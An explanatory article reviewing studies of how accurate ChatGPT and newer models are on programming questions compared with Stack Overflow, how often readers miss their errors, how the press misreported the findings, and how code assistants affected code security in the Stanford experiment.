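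*Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI* (2023) comes closer to a fair comparison because it scored human and ChatGPT answers on the same aspects. The human answers were consistently better, by 10% on the overall score. We can't convert an overall score into an error rate, but a 10% advantage is much smaller than the gap readers would infer from the 52% alone if they assumed that human answers were always right.

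Finally, Kabir and colleagues asked each question once and used the first answer, whereas real users can reply. The C++ beginner could have told ChatGPT that the program still crashed, and might have got the right fix on the second or third attempt, or another wrong one. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that writing suitable follow-up questions for all 517 cases would have been too much work.

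ChatGPT's replies to the same question also vary from one attempt to the next. But over hundreds of questions, lucky and unlucky replies should roughly cancel out, so the 52% is a reasonable estimate of the error rate for first replies to this set of questions. We can't tell from the study which of the wrong answers would have been right on a second try.

### The GPT-4 check

OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, but only to people who paid $20 a month. Kabir and colleagues used GPT-3.5 because far more people used it, especially students and programmers in poorer countries. For a rough comparison, they gave GPT-4 21 randomly chosen questions that GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly. GPT-4 answered 6 correctly and made the same types of error on the other 15.

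They conclude that GPT-4 was slightly better but still had a high rate of inaccuracy. That rate is hard to judge from the check, since all 21 questions were ones that GPT-3.5 had failed. If GPT-4 got everything right that GPT-3.5 had got right, its error rate on the full set would be 15/21 of 52%, or about 37%. With only 21 questions, though, its true success rate on the ones GPT-3.5 failed could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 50%, which would put its overall error rate between about 26% and 45%. GPT-4 may also have failed some questions that GPT-3.5 got right, which would make its error rate higher.

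The first half is also less certain than it looks. Because ChatGPT's replies vary, GPT-3.5 would probably have got a few of the 21 right if the researchers had asked it again. They didn't try this, so some of the 6 successes may be due to a second attempt rather than a better model.

The 52% figure is therefore best read as a result for one free model's first replies in 2023, judged by a strict standard, and later models need to be tested separately.

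## Which answers readers preferred and which errors they missed

To see how often readers notice errors in ChatGPT's answers, Kabir and colleagues took eight of their 517 questions and showed 12 programmers both ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human one. The programmers preferred the human answer about 65% of the time and ChatGPT's about 35%. They failed to identify 39% of ChatGPT's incorrect answers as incorrect.

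Programmers in the study preferred the other answers to ChatGPT's most of the time, though many news reports described them as preferring or trusting ChatGPT despite its mistakes. The study is also very small, and some of its percentages are inconsistent with each other.

### How the comparison worked

The researchers recruited the 12 participants by word of mouth. Seven were graduate students, four were undergraduates and one was a professional software engineer. Eight called themselves proficient programmers, three competent and one a beginner. They knew Stack Overflow much better than ChatGPT. Nine used Stack Overflow very often or all the time, while six used ChatGPT seldom or never.

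The researchers picked the eight questions at random from those they had already labelled, five that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly and three that it had answered correctly. Participants therefore saw a higher share of incorrect answers (62.5%) than the full set contained (52%). Six of the questions were about web development (JavaScript, PHP, or HTML and CSS), and the other two were about C++ and Python.

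Each question had its own page in an online survey. Participants rated their familiarity with the topic and read the question. They then read one answer, scored it from 1 to 5 for correctness, comprehensiveness, conciseness and usefulness, and did the same for the other answer. Finally, they chose the answer they preferred, guessed which one a machine had written, and said which one was incorrect, with "none" as a third option. The survey showed the two answers in random order, with similar fonts and code formatting, and didn't name the source of either.

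The researchers encouraged participants to check the answers with Google, tutorials and documentation, and watched to make sure nobody consulted Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Participants could also run code, but only in a separate program.

Each participant had 20 minutes and could skip questions on unfamiliar topics. All of them used the full time and completed about five questions on average, which gave 56 rated pairs of answers out of a possible 96. That left a little over four minutes per question to read the question and two answers and fill in 13 survey items. The researchers had needed about 25 minutes to label a single answer.

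### What the participants preferred

The average ratings agree with the choices:

| Rating (1 to 5) | Human answer | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.41 | 3.21 |
| Usefulness | 4.21 | 3.42 |
| Conciseness | 4.16 | 3.69 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.89 | 3.98 |

The differences in correctness, usefulness and conciseness were statistically significant, but the difference in comprehensiveness was not. This fits poorly with the usual account of the study, that readers preferred ChatGPT's answers because they were comprehensive. ChatGPT's answers may have seemed more comprehensive in the pairs where participants chose them, but participants did not find them more comprehensive than human answers in general.

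ChatGPT's average correctness rating of 3.21 covers both its correct and incorrect answers. If participants rated its correct answers as highly as the human ones, and rated all eight questions equally often, its incorrect answers averaged about 2.5 (0.375 × 4.41 + 0.625 × 2.5 ≈ 3.21). So participants probably noticed that something was wrong with many of the incorrect answers.

Although the study hid the source of each answer, participants correctly guessed which one came from ChatGPT 80.75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. (The preprint gives the share of wrong guesses as 14.25%, which leaves 5% unexplained and may be a misprint for 19.25%.) Ten participants relied on features of the language, such as formality, and seven on length. Six mentioned the writing style, including "good grammar" and a layout of header, body and summary. Five recognized ChatGPT by errors that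 they thought a person would not make, and five by the absence of tricks that only an experienced programmer would know.

Some choices may therefore reflect a participant's general opinion of ChatGPT. Participants who recognized its answers could have judged them more harshly because they distrusted it, or more favorably because it impressed them. The published results do not separate the choices of participants who recognized the source from the rest.

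### Which errors they missed

Participants overlooked 39.34% of the incorrect answers. The researchers observed that participants usually caught an error only when it was obvious. They often missed or underestimated errors that required documentation or a programming tool to expose. Two of the 12 participants even marked an answer with an obvious error as correct and preferred it.

Ten participants looked for errors by reading the answer and asking whether its reasoning made sense. Seven looked up unfamiliar terms and concepts, and four compared the two answers to see which was more convincing. Checking the reasoning is quick, but it works badly when an answer's explanation is consistent with its faulty code, as in the invented averaging function that fails on an empty list.

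It is unclear whether people overlook more or fewer errors in ordinary use than in the survey. Survey participants had to say which answer was incorrect, so they had a reason to be suspicious, and they had a second answer for comparison. Someone who asks a chatbot usually has neither. But that person also has a real program to try the answer on, usually has more than four minutes, and will often find out that the code doesn't work. The study didn't measure the size of these opposing effects.

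We can't tell from the overlook rate alone how well participants distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. We also need to know how often they marked correct answers as incorrect, since someone could catch every error by rejecting every answer. Participants recognized ChatGPT's answers 81% of the time, so if they had marked every answer they thought was ChatGPT's as incorrect, they would have caught about 81% of its incorrect answers instead of 61%. They would also have wrongly rejected most of its correct answers.

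### The reasons they gave

After the survey, the researchers interviewed each participant for about 10 minutes about their responses. Ten of the 12 named correctness as the main factor in their preferences. Eight mentioned qualities such as conciseness and comprehensiveness, and six said they valued an insightful and informative answer.

Six of the 12 participants mentioned language style. Four gave ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language as a reason for choosing its answers, and the other two preferred the casual, spontaneous style of the human answers. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". The counts do not show how many of the four participants' choices were affected by ChatGPT's language.

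Five participants mentioned the look of an answer, such as its highlighting and color scheme, although the researchers had tried to make the two answers look alike. Either some visible differences remained, or these participants were wrong about what had influenced them.

The interviewers also asked participants why they had missed errors. Seven said they had believed ChatGPT's answers because the explanations were logical and insightful and the solutions were comprehensive and easy to read. Two said they had trusted incorrect answers because ChatGPT wrote much like a person.

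Six participants blamed their own lack of expertise for missing errors. The researchers tested this explanation by checking whether participants' self-rated familiarity with a topic was related to missing the error, and found no significant relation. This is weak evidence that familiarity makes no difference. If participants rated 35 pairs with an incorrect ChatGPT answer (five-eighths of 56) and knew the topic well in half of them, the miss rates in the two halves would have had to differ by roughly 32 percentage points to reach statistical significance. If familiar readers had missed 30% of errors and unfamiliar readers 50%, the test would probably not have detected the difference. Participants could also skip topics they didn't know, so the data may include very few of the least familiar readers.

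The reported reasons for missing errors don't include lack of time, even though every participant used all 20 minutes. Participants may not have felt hurried, or, having just learned that they missed an error, they may have found it easier to say that the answer was persuasive than that they had skimmed it.

Ten participants stressed that programmers should verify ChatGPT's answers before using them. They asked for links to official documentation and a way to run the code on the spot. Kabir and colleagues recommended that every answer include its level of uncertainty. At the time, ChatGPT's interface had only a general warning that it might produce inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts", with no mention of code.

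### Is 77% more than we should expect?

Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77.27% were incorrect. Kabir and colleagues discuss this under the heading "Users get tricked by appearance". But most of the ChatGPT answers in the study were incorrect, so most of the preferred ones would have been incorrect even if neither the errors nor the polish that hides them had attracted readers.

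The following calculations are based on the published percentages and do not come from the paper. If participants had ignored correctness and rated all eight questions equally often, 5/8, or 62.5%, of their ChatGPT choices would have been incorrect answers. The reported 77.27% matches 17 of 22 choices, compared with about 14 at 62.5%. Under the same assumptions, chance would produce 17 or more about one time in nine.

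A 95% confidence interval leads to much the same conclusion. It gives the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with a result, and for 17 out of 22 it runs from about 57% to 90%, which includes 62.5%. The interval should probably be wider, because the calculation treats the 22 choices as independent, but they came from at most 12 people and eight questions.

The 62.5% baseline may also be wrong. All participants saw the questions in the same order and ran out of time, so they presumably rated early questions more often than later ones. If they rated only the first five, the share with an incorrect ChatGPT answer could have been anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on the order. If 43 of the 56 pairs included an incorrect ChatGPT answer, we should expect 77% from people who ignored correctness.

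Of the 22 ChatGPT answers that participants chose, 17 (77%) were incorrect. If participants had been twice as likely to choose ChatGPT's answer when it was correct, that share would have been only about 45%, assuming that they rated the questions equally often. On the same assumption, they chose ChatGPT in 17 of 35 pairs (49%) when it was wrong and in 5 of 21 (24%) when it was right. That gap could easily be due to chance or to the particular questions, but there is no sign here that correctness helped ChatGPT's answers, even though ten participants named it as their main criterion.

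Some participants probably chose an incorrect answer after spotting its error. If 35 pairs had an incorrect ChatGPT answer and participants overlooked 39% of the errors, they missed about 14. They chose 17 of the 35 incorrect answers, so they would have chosen at least three that they had just marked as incorrect. These counts are uncertain, but the result would fit earlier research, cited by Kabir and colleagues, in which programmers liked GitHub Copilot as a convenient starting point despite its limitations.

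### Percentages without counts

Apart from the total of 56 pairs, Kabir and colleagues give percentages for these results and not the numbers of choices behind them. Working backwards, these are the smallest whole-number fractions that round to each published figure:

| Published result | Percentage | Smallest fraction that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for ChatGPT | 34.82% | 39 of 112 |
| Incorrect answers among those choices | 77.27% | 17 of 22 |
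| Errors overlooked | 39.34% | 24 of 61 |

None of these figures agrees with the others. A share of 39 out of 112 equals 19.5 out of 56, which is not a whole number of choices. If participants chose ChatGPT 22 times, as the second row suggests, its share of 56 choices would be 39.29%, not 34.82%. The overlook rate requires at least 61 judgements, but the study had fewer pairs than that, and only some of them had an incorrect ChatGPT answer.

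A possible explanation is that the researchers calculated a percentage for each of the 12 participants and then averaged them. Such an average need not match any whole number of comparisons divided by the total. For example, if one participant chose ChatGPT in one of two comparisons and another in one of eight, their individual shares average 31%, but together they chose it in two of ten, or 20%. If the researchers did this, the 77.27% might also be an average, and its match with 17 out of 22 might be a coincidence.

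These discrepancies add to the uncertainty, but ChatGPT's share is below half at both 35% and 39%. If the 56 choices are treated as independent, the 95% interval for a share of 35% is about 24% to 48%. If readers were equally likely to choose either source, a result at least as lopsided as 22 choices out of 56 would occur about 14% of the time, so a simple test can't rule out an even split. The interval for the rate of overlooked errors is about 25% to 56%, if 35 pairs had an incorrect ChatGPT answer. "A third of choices" and "two errors in five" are therefore reasonable summaries of these sessions, but only rough guides to what other programmers would do.

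### Did the style cause the choices?

According to the paper's abstract, participants preferred ChatGPT's answers "due to" their comprehensiveness and well-articulated style. This explanation is plausible, but the study was not designed to test it.

Each pair contained one answer by ChatGPT and one by a person. The two differed in tone, structure, length, proposed solution and amount of explanation, and often in whether they were correct. Any of these differences could have led a participant to choose ChatGPT's answer. A beginner might choose a polite answer over a curt one because of its tone, or because it explained a step that the curt one left out.

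To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the content fixed. They could write two explanations of the faulty averaging function that make the same claims, one friendly and organized and the other blunt and untidy, then randomly assign each reader to one of them. If more readers of the friendly version missed the problem with empty lists, the style would have caused the difference. Later experiments on how people rate model answers vary style in this way.

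The interviews can't fill this gap. Participants explained their choices afterwards, and people don't always know what influenced them. When participants explained why they had missed an error, they already knew they had missed it. One researcher sorted the 12 transcripts into themes in about six hours, and no one else checked the sorting.

The interviews also do not show how style might have affected participants' preferences. It could have made an incorrect answer look correct, so that participants who wanted the correct answer picked the wrong one. Or participants could have seen the error and preferred the answer anyway because it was pleasant to read and easy to fix. The first would be a much bigger problem. The comments of the seven participants who said ChatGPT's explanations had convinced them suggest the first explanation. Comparing the correctness scores of the incorrect answers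 that participants chose with those they rejected would be a better test, but the published averages do not separate the two groups.

### How the press reported it

The August 2023 preprint, then titled *Who Answers It Better?*, gave the share of cases in which users preferred ChatGPT's responses as 39.34% in its abstract but 34.82% in its results section. The abstract had apparently used the figure for overlooked errors, which the results section gave as 39.34%. ITPro repeated the abstract's preference figure the same month.

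The researchers corrected this before presenting the study at a conference in May 2024. The new abstract gave 35% for preferences and 39% for overlooked errors. Novak (2024) quoted both figures correctly in *ChatGPT is wrong a lot when it answers programming questions, study says*.

Other reports mistook the share of choices for a share of people. Tech Monitor wrote that 34% of users preferred ChatGPT's answers, and Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT gives flawed answers to programmers* reported that nearly 40% of participants did. With 12 participants, that would mean four or five people favored ChatGPT and the rest favored Stack Overflow. But each participant made several choices and could prefer ChatGPT's answer on one question and the human answer on the next, so the study measured how often ChatGPT's answers were chosen, not how many programmers favored it overall.

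ITPro also reported that more than three-quarters of the "preferred answers" were wrong, without adding that this covered only the preferred answers from ChatGPT. A reader would conclude that programmers usually choose wrong answers. In fact about 27% of all choices went to an incorrect ChatGPT answer, since 77% of 35% is 27%. (With 17 choices out of 56, it would be 30%.)

The reported rate of overlooked errors also grew. HotHardware's *Why You Shouldn't Trust ChatGPT's Answers To Software Engineering Questions* gave it as "some 40%" and, in the next sentence, as "nearly half the time".

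Participants rated ChatGPT's answers as less correct than the human ones by more than a point out of five, and chose them about half as often. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) omitted that only a minority of choices favoured ChatGPT. Its headline added that "people trust it anyway", and the article claimed that people were "more likely to trust its answers" because ChatGPT was so polite and well-spoken.

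According to a summary labeled "AI generated" in *Purdue Study* (2024), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, "about one-third of developers still trusted [ChatGPT's] confident responses". The one-third is a share of choices, not of developers. Participants chose which of two answers they preferred, which they could do without trusting either. Most said they would want to verify ChatGPT's answers before using them.

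## Chatbots and Stack Overflow on practical tasks and with newer models

The 12 programmers in the Purdue study judged answers without having to use them. In *Which is a better programming assistant?*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) gave 44 computer science students one programming task each and let them use either ChatGPT or Stack Overflow for help. The ChatGPT users did much better on algorithm puzzles, while the Stack Overflow users did somewhat better at fixing bugs.

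### Solving tasks with each source

Three of the six tasks were algorithm puzzles, such as counting the prime numbers up to a given limit. One required students to install and use existing libraries to extract text from images, and two required them to repair faulty programs. The researchers matched students to tasks by their courses and experience, then randomly assigned the students on each task to one of the two tools. Everyone had an hour and could use no other help. The paper doesn't give the version of ChatGPT.

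Scores out of 100 depended mainly on how many automatic tests a program passed, how many characters it read correctly or how well the student had repaired it. With only three to five students per group, it is possible to show every score:

| Task | ChatGPT users | Average | Stack Overflow users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle: string matching | 0, 80, 80, 100, 100 | 72.0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0 |
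| Puzzle: longest subsequence | 2, 2, 5, 20, 50 | 15.8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0 |
| Puzzle: counting primes | 5, 40, 40 | 28.3 | 5, 5, 35 | 15.0 |
| Library: text from images | 10, 78, 81 | 56.2 | 0, 0, 82 | 27.4 |
| Debugging: largest rectangle | 0, 90, 90, 100 | 70.0 | 90, 90, 90 | 90.0 |
| Debugging: wine classifier | 45, 60, 80 | 61.7 | 55, 80, 100 | 78.3 |

Liu and colleagues call several of these differences significant but report no significance test. ChatGPT's advantage on puzzles looks real, at least for string matching, where four of five ChatGPT users scored 80 or more and every Stack Overflow user scored zero. The other results are much weaker. A Stack Overflow user got the best score on the library task. On the rectangle task, ChatGPT's average was lower only because one student scored zero, and without that score ChatGPT would lead by 93 to 90.

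The puzzles also suited ChatGPT because they came from public practice sites, so it may have seen solutions to them during training. The Stack Overflow users could search for old answers, but they could not count on a reply to a new question within an hour. One of them complained, "I can only find answers to solved problems."

ChatGPT users got a program running sooner. On the prime-counting puzzle they took 16 minutes on average, compared with 31 for Stack Overflow users. Liu and colleagues report that ChatGPT users then needed longer to get from a running program to one that passed a test, possibly because of errors in ChatGPT's answers. The evidence for this second difference is thin, because one student accounts for all of it on the prime-counting puzzle, and on the other two puzzles most Stack Overflow users first ran their code with little of the hour left.

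After the task, the students rated how helpful their tool had been. ChatGPT averaged 4.0 out of 5 and Stack Overflow 2.5. But ChatGPT users complained far more about errors. They mentioned wrong or outdated answers 25 times (some of the 23 students did so more than once), while Stack Overflow users mentioned bad answers only three times. Seven comments about ChatGPT mentioned having to understand code the students hadn't written themselves before they could improve it. Stack Overflow users mostly complained that there were too few relevant answers (11 mentions), that answers lacked detailed explanations (6) or that the site gave them no ideas (6).

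The ChatGPT users knew that it made mistakes and still found it helpful, whereas readers in the Purdue study preferred the human answers about two-thirds of the time. People might judge an answer differently when they use it than when they read it.

The Purdue researchers gave each reader a human answer to exactly the right question, whereas Liu and colleagues' students using Stack Overflow had to find a suitable answer, if there was one, and adapt it. Students using ChatGPT could run its code, see it fail and ask again, but the Purdue readers judged a single fixed reply. Liu and colleagues scored the final program, so an answer with a false sentence could still lead to a program that passed every test. The Purdue team would have counted that answer as incorrect.

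ChatGPT may therefore have given worse answers and still helped people write programs that scored better, although the scores took no account of security.

### Similarity to the accepted answer

In *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-7b on 768 Stack Overflow questions, half from the five months before ChatGPT's release and half from the five months after. LLaMA-2-7b is a small model from Meta that people can run on their own machines. The researchers measured how closely each answer resembled the accepted one, although they wanted to measure reliability.

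To do this, they used a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts about similar things get similar lists. They then compared the lists for the two answers, *a* and *b*, by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The bottom line removes the effect of the lists' overall size. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

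GPT-3.5's answers scored 0.64 on average and LLaMA's 0.62, a small but statistically significant difference. These scores don't measure how many answers were correct, as two of the paper's examples show. One person asked how to list the keys that had empty values in a Java table. LLaMA's answer scored 0.89, but its code returned the empty values instead of the keys. Another person asked how to export a certain kind of PDF form from the program Power BI. The accepted answer was that this was impossible. ChatGPT correctly said the same but then suggested alternatives, and its answer scored 0.10.

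Da Silva and colleagues also asked the two models to judge whether the answers matched in meaning, and measured agreement between verdicts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the two models was 0.02. ChatGPT's agreement with itself over three runs was only 0.34, and its agreement with a researcher who had labelled a sample by hand was −0.21. The team rightly abandoned these verdicts. Later models are probably better judges, but these results are a reason for caution about studies in which one model grades another.

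Whether similarity to the accepted answer indicates quality also depends on how good the accepted answer is. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), outside evaluators saw only the text of two answers to each of 184 questions and chose the better one. They agreed with Stack Overflow's choice 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A chatbot's answer could therefore differ from the accepted one because it is worse or better, or because the question has several good answers.

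Neither model scored differently on questions from before and after ChatGPT's release, but the Purdue team found more errors on the newer questions. The two results may be compatible because all of Da Silva's questions dated from July 2022 or later, after GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, while the Purdue sample included much older questions that could have been in that data.

The study is more useful for showing where the models struggled. Questions about frameworks and libraries (ready-made code that programmers build on) made up 40% of those on which ChatGPT's answers least resembled the accepted ones, but only 24% of those on which they matched most closely. For questions about programming languages themselves, the shares were 21% and 41%. The models had little trouble with popular, standard features but did worse on rarely used ones and on unwritten conventions that everyone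 in a community knows.

Missing context was another cause. In one case, a web application kept users logged in after they clicked "log out", and the question linked to some of the code. Two parts of the application used different addresses for the same computer, so the browser didn't store its cookies properly. The models couldn't open the link and gave general advice about checking the set-up. Framework questions with poorly matching answers more often contained outside links, and more often had code without an error message or a description of the expected result.

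Some people went back to Stack Overflow when ChatGPT's answers failed. Da Silva and colleagues found 2,193 questions that mentioned ChatGPT in the five months after its release, and read a sample of them. In one, ChatGPT had recommended a library for handling time zones, and the person who replied warned that it was out of date.

### Security flaws in both sources

The Purdue study gives no error rate for human answers, but Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, compared the security of human and chatbot code. They asked GPT-3.5 security-related Stack Overflow questions about Java, then ran its code and the code from the Stack Overflow answers through CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaws without running it.

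CodeQL needs code that compiles, meaning that the computer can translate it into a runnable program. Most snippets on Stack Overflow are fragments and don't. The researchers started with 3,739 snippets and ended with 108 pairs:

| | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets with at least one flaw | 87 (81%) | 83 (77%) |
| Total flaws | 248 | 302 |
| Hard-coded passwords or keys | 36 | 20 |
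| Badly seeded random numbers | 0 | 16 |

The paper's abstract reports 20% fewer vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's code, though ChatGPT's total of 248 is 18% less than Stack Overflow's 302. (The difference is 20% of the average of the two totals.) The abstract also reports that the difference is statistically significant. It is significant in a test that treats all 550 vulnerabilities as independent, but vulnerabilities cluster, and a single Stack Overflow snippet had 24. When Hamer and colleagues compared the number of vulnerabilities per snippet, the difference was not significant, and slightly more of ChatGPT's snippets had at least one. Overall, the two sources seem about equally insecure.

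The ChatGPT and Stack Overflow snippets were insecure in different ways, though. Weak encryption was the most common problem in both, but only 25% of the flaws appeared in both versions when the researchers counted each kind of flaw once per snippet. A programmer who switched from Stack Overflow to ChatGPT would have been less likely to get predictable "random" numbers and more likely to get a password written into the code.

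Hamer and colleagues deliberately chose security questions, so the 77% does not estimate how much of all Stack Overflow code is insecure. Some of what CodeQL reported, such as conditions that are always true, is poor code rather than a security vulnerability. The answers also dated from 2017 or earlier. Still, people do copy insecure Stack Overflow code into real products. In the study of Android apps cited by Perry and colleagues, almost all the apps with code copied from Stack Overflow had vulnerabilities.

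### Tests of models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still make mistakes on questions that programmers really ask, so the 2023 results are not simply obsolete. The number of mistakes depends heavily on the questions and on what counts as a mistake.

Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026), in *RubberDuckBench*, gave 20 models 15 questions about code in real projects, adapted from programmers' code review comments. They graded every answer by hand against a detailed marking scheme. With partial credit, the best score was 69%, by Grok 4, with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 just behind. But each model answered each question three times, and none earned full marks all three times on more than two questions.

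Full marks were hard to get, because an answer lost points for omissions even if everything in it was true. The share of answers containing false or invented information is closer to the Purdue standard. It averaged 58% across the models and was 40% for Grok 4. These figures are similar to the 52% from 2023, but there were only 15 questions, all about one project's code and different from typical Stack Overflow questions, so the similarity doesn't show that models have stopped improving.

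Chatbots also do poorly on questions based on a misconception. Programmers call it an "XY problem" when someone wants to achieve X, wrongly thinks Y is the way to do it, and asks only about Y. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,557 such questions from Stack Overflow. The models identified the misconception in 47% to 60% of their answers, compared with 81% for the accepted human answers.

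This comparison favors the humans, because the researchers chose threads in which someone had already identified the question as an XY problem, and they used the human answers to work out what the asker really needed. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers, although its grades agreed reasonably well with people's on a sample. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about ordinary questions. The kind of error is more interesting, because misunderstood questions were the most common fault in ChatGPT's incorrect answers in 2023, and Kabir and colleagues expected misunderstandings to be harder to fix than invented facts.

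The models were better at recognizing a good answer than at writing one. In a test by Yerukola and colleagues, the models chose a reply that addressed the real problem over a literal one 71% to 84% of the time.

Programmers still find newer models' incorrect answers clear. In *SWE-QA* (2025), people rated GPT-5.1's answers to questions about whole code projects, without knowing which of five set-ups had produced each one. They gave what appears to be the plain model, with no help searching the project, an average of 18.1 out of 20 for clarity and 8.8 for correctness. The raters had a reference answer, so the scores don't show whether they would have noticed the errors on their own. *SWE-QA* comes closest of these newer studies to repeating the Purdue reader test, but it compared only versions of one system and included no Stack Overflow answers, so it can't show which source programmers would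 prefer today.

Newer models can do very well on short exercises with a fixed correct output. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was right almost every time. Results varied more for the GPT-5 family, and GPT-5.1 did better than the smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. The choice of exercise predicted success better than the choice of model did, so a model's results on one set of questions are a poor guide to its results on another.

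Newer models still make logic errors, too. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and a DeepSeek model. One task involved comparing genetic sequences from different species, and some of the models wrote code that also compared a species with itself, such as a horse with a horse.

Treating the 52% and any of these figures as a trend would be misleading. So would including Da Silva's similarity scores or Hamer's counts of flaws, which don't measure whether an answer was correct. To update the 52% properly, researchers would have to give a current model a similar mix of Stack Overflow questions and check each sentence by the same strict standard. The questions would also have to be newer than the model's training data. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), which tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Stack Overflow questions, concluded that much of their better performance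 probably came from having seen the questions and answers in training. Collecting a fresh sample of 517 would now take some time because the site gets so few new questions.

### If fewer answers are wrong

Suppose that a current chatbot does make fewer errors on ordinary programming questions. The number of answers that mislead people also depends on how many of the errors they overlook:

misleading share = error rate × overlook rate

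In the Purdue figures, 52% of answers were wrong and readers overlooked 39% of errors, so about 20 answers in every 100 would mislead them (52% × 39%). This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different sets of questions. If a newer chatbot got 20% of answers wrong and readers still overlooked 39% of errors, about 8 answers in 100 would mislead them. If the remaining errors were harder to spot and readers overlooked 80% of them, the number would be 16. If readers trusted the chatbot so much that they stopped checking, it would be 20, the same as in 2023.

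The remaining errors could be harder to spot, for two reasons. A chatbot that can run its own code may fix syntax errors and calls to non-existent functions before anyone sees the answer, but running the code is less likely to reveal that it solves the wrong problem. Readers would also have less reason to check answers, because they would find errors less often. At the Purdue rates, someone would find about one error for every three answers checked. With the more pessimistic figures for the newer chatbot (20% wrong, 80% of errors overlooked), they would find one for every 25.

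But some of the remaining errors may be easy to notice. If a chatbot recommends a function that a library has since removed, the code will fail the first time someone runs it. None of the studies above measured whether errors have become harder to spot. To find out, researchers could show programmers incorrect answers from an older and a newer model, mixed with correct ones, and compare how many of each model's errors they miss.

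## The Stanford experiment on code security and confidence

Running a program rarely reveals a security flaw, so a programmer can submit vulnerable code without reason to doubt it. Perry and colleagues tested whether a code assistant makes this more likely. Participants with the assistant submitted secure solutions less often than those without it on four of five tasks, and on all five they were more confident that their solutions were secure. The researchers call the difference in security significant in their abstract, but in their overall analysis it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

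### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 54 people at two large US universities and four companies. Some quit or failed a short test of whether they could read a loop, which left 47. Two-thirds of these were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% (seven people) were professionals. Each received a $30 gift card for up to two hours of work.

The researchers then randomly assigned participants to two groups, with a two-to-one ratio favoring the assistant group because they also wanted to study how people used the assistant. This gave them 33 assistant users and 14 controls. Everyone wrote and ran code in the same program, and everyone could search the web. The assistant users also had a panel where they could type a request or the start of some code, get code back from OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 model, and copy it into their solution.

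The experiment compares programmers who had the web and an assistant with programmers who had only the web. The control group could not have used ChatGPT, because Perry and colleagues posted the first version of their results on 7 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT was released.

The researchers analysed five tasks:

- **Encryption (Python):** encrypt and decrypt a text with a given key.
- **Signing (Python):** sign a message with a given key, so that others can check who wrote it and that nobody has changed it.
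- **File access (Python):** open the file at a given path, but refuse any file outside the folder `/safedir`.
- **Database (JavaScript):** add a student's name and age to a database table.
- **Number formatting (C):** turn a number such as 7000000 into the text "7,000,000".

The researchers dropped a sixth task, about showing a user's text in a browser, because its wording was too vague. Only the file-access task stated a security requirement, but they had told all participants that the problems were "security-related". That probably made people more careful than they would be at work.

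Two of the researchers read all the solutions, listed the mistakes and ranked them by severity to define grades for each task. An encryption solution, for example, was graded secure if it had no security mistakes, partially secure if it left out a check for tampering, and insecure if it used a trivial cipher, such as one that swaps each letter for another. Two raters then graded every solution. They agreed well on security, with kappas between 0.68 and 0.88, and three of the researchers settled disagreements by majority vote. The paper doesn't mention hiding from the raters which group had written each solution.

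### Results by task

The numbers of people in brackets follow from the published percentages:

| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Correct, with assistant | Correct, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 21% (7) | 43% (6) | 67% | 79% |
| Signing | 3% (1) | 21% (3) | 55% | 64% |
| File access | 12% (4) | 29% (4) | 45% | 36% |
| Database | 36% (12) | 50% (7) | 52% | 64% |
| Number formatting | 21% (7) | 14% (2) | 15% | 21% |

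The clearest result was for encryption, where about half of the assistant users (17 of 33) submitted insecure code, compared with 2 of the 14 controls. Codex often returned code that encrypted and decrypted text, as the task required, but used a cipher that was easy to break.

On the signing task, Codex tended to use libraries with a poor source of random numbers. An attacker who guesses the random number used in this kind of signature can work out the secret key. The documentation of these libraries warned that they were insecure. In a 2023 lecture about the experiment, Perry and colleagues said the control group did better because they had read such documentation, while assistant users relied on Codex.

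That explanation doesn't fit the signing grades well. Poor randomness was the only security mistake in 61% of the assistant users' solutions and 64% of the controls'. The groups differed more in how many solutions the raters couldn't grade for security, usually because the code didn't run or was missing. These made up 36% of solutions with the assistant and 14% without.

For the database task, the paper reports that 36% of assistant users and 7% of controls wrote code with an SQL injection flaw. However, its table of grades shows insecure solutions from 21% of controls, which is three people instead of one. The 7% figure also appears in the November 2022 version, which was written before the researchers revised their grades, so it is probably left over from that version. If 21% is correct, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

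The C results were mixed. More assistant users wrote secure solutions, but none of those seven solutions did what the task asked. Some printed the number instead of returning it, for example. Code that does less has fewer places for a flaw. Codex also kept answering in JavaScript or Go, and no participant copied its output directly into a C solution. The task is therefore weak evidence about the effect of an assistant that can write C. A separate experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, which used only C, found just 10% more security bugs with an assistant, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

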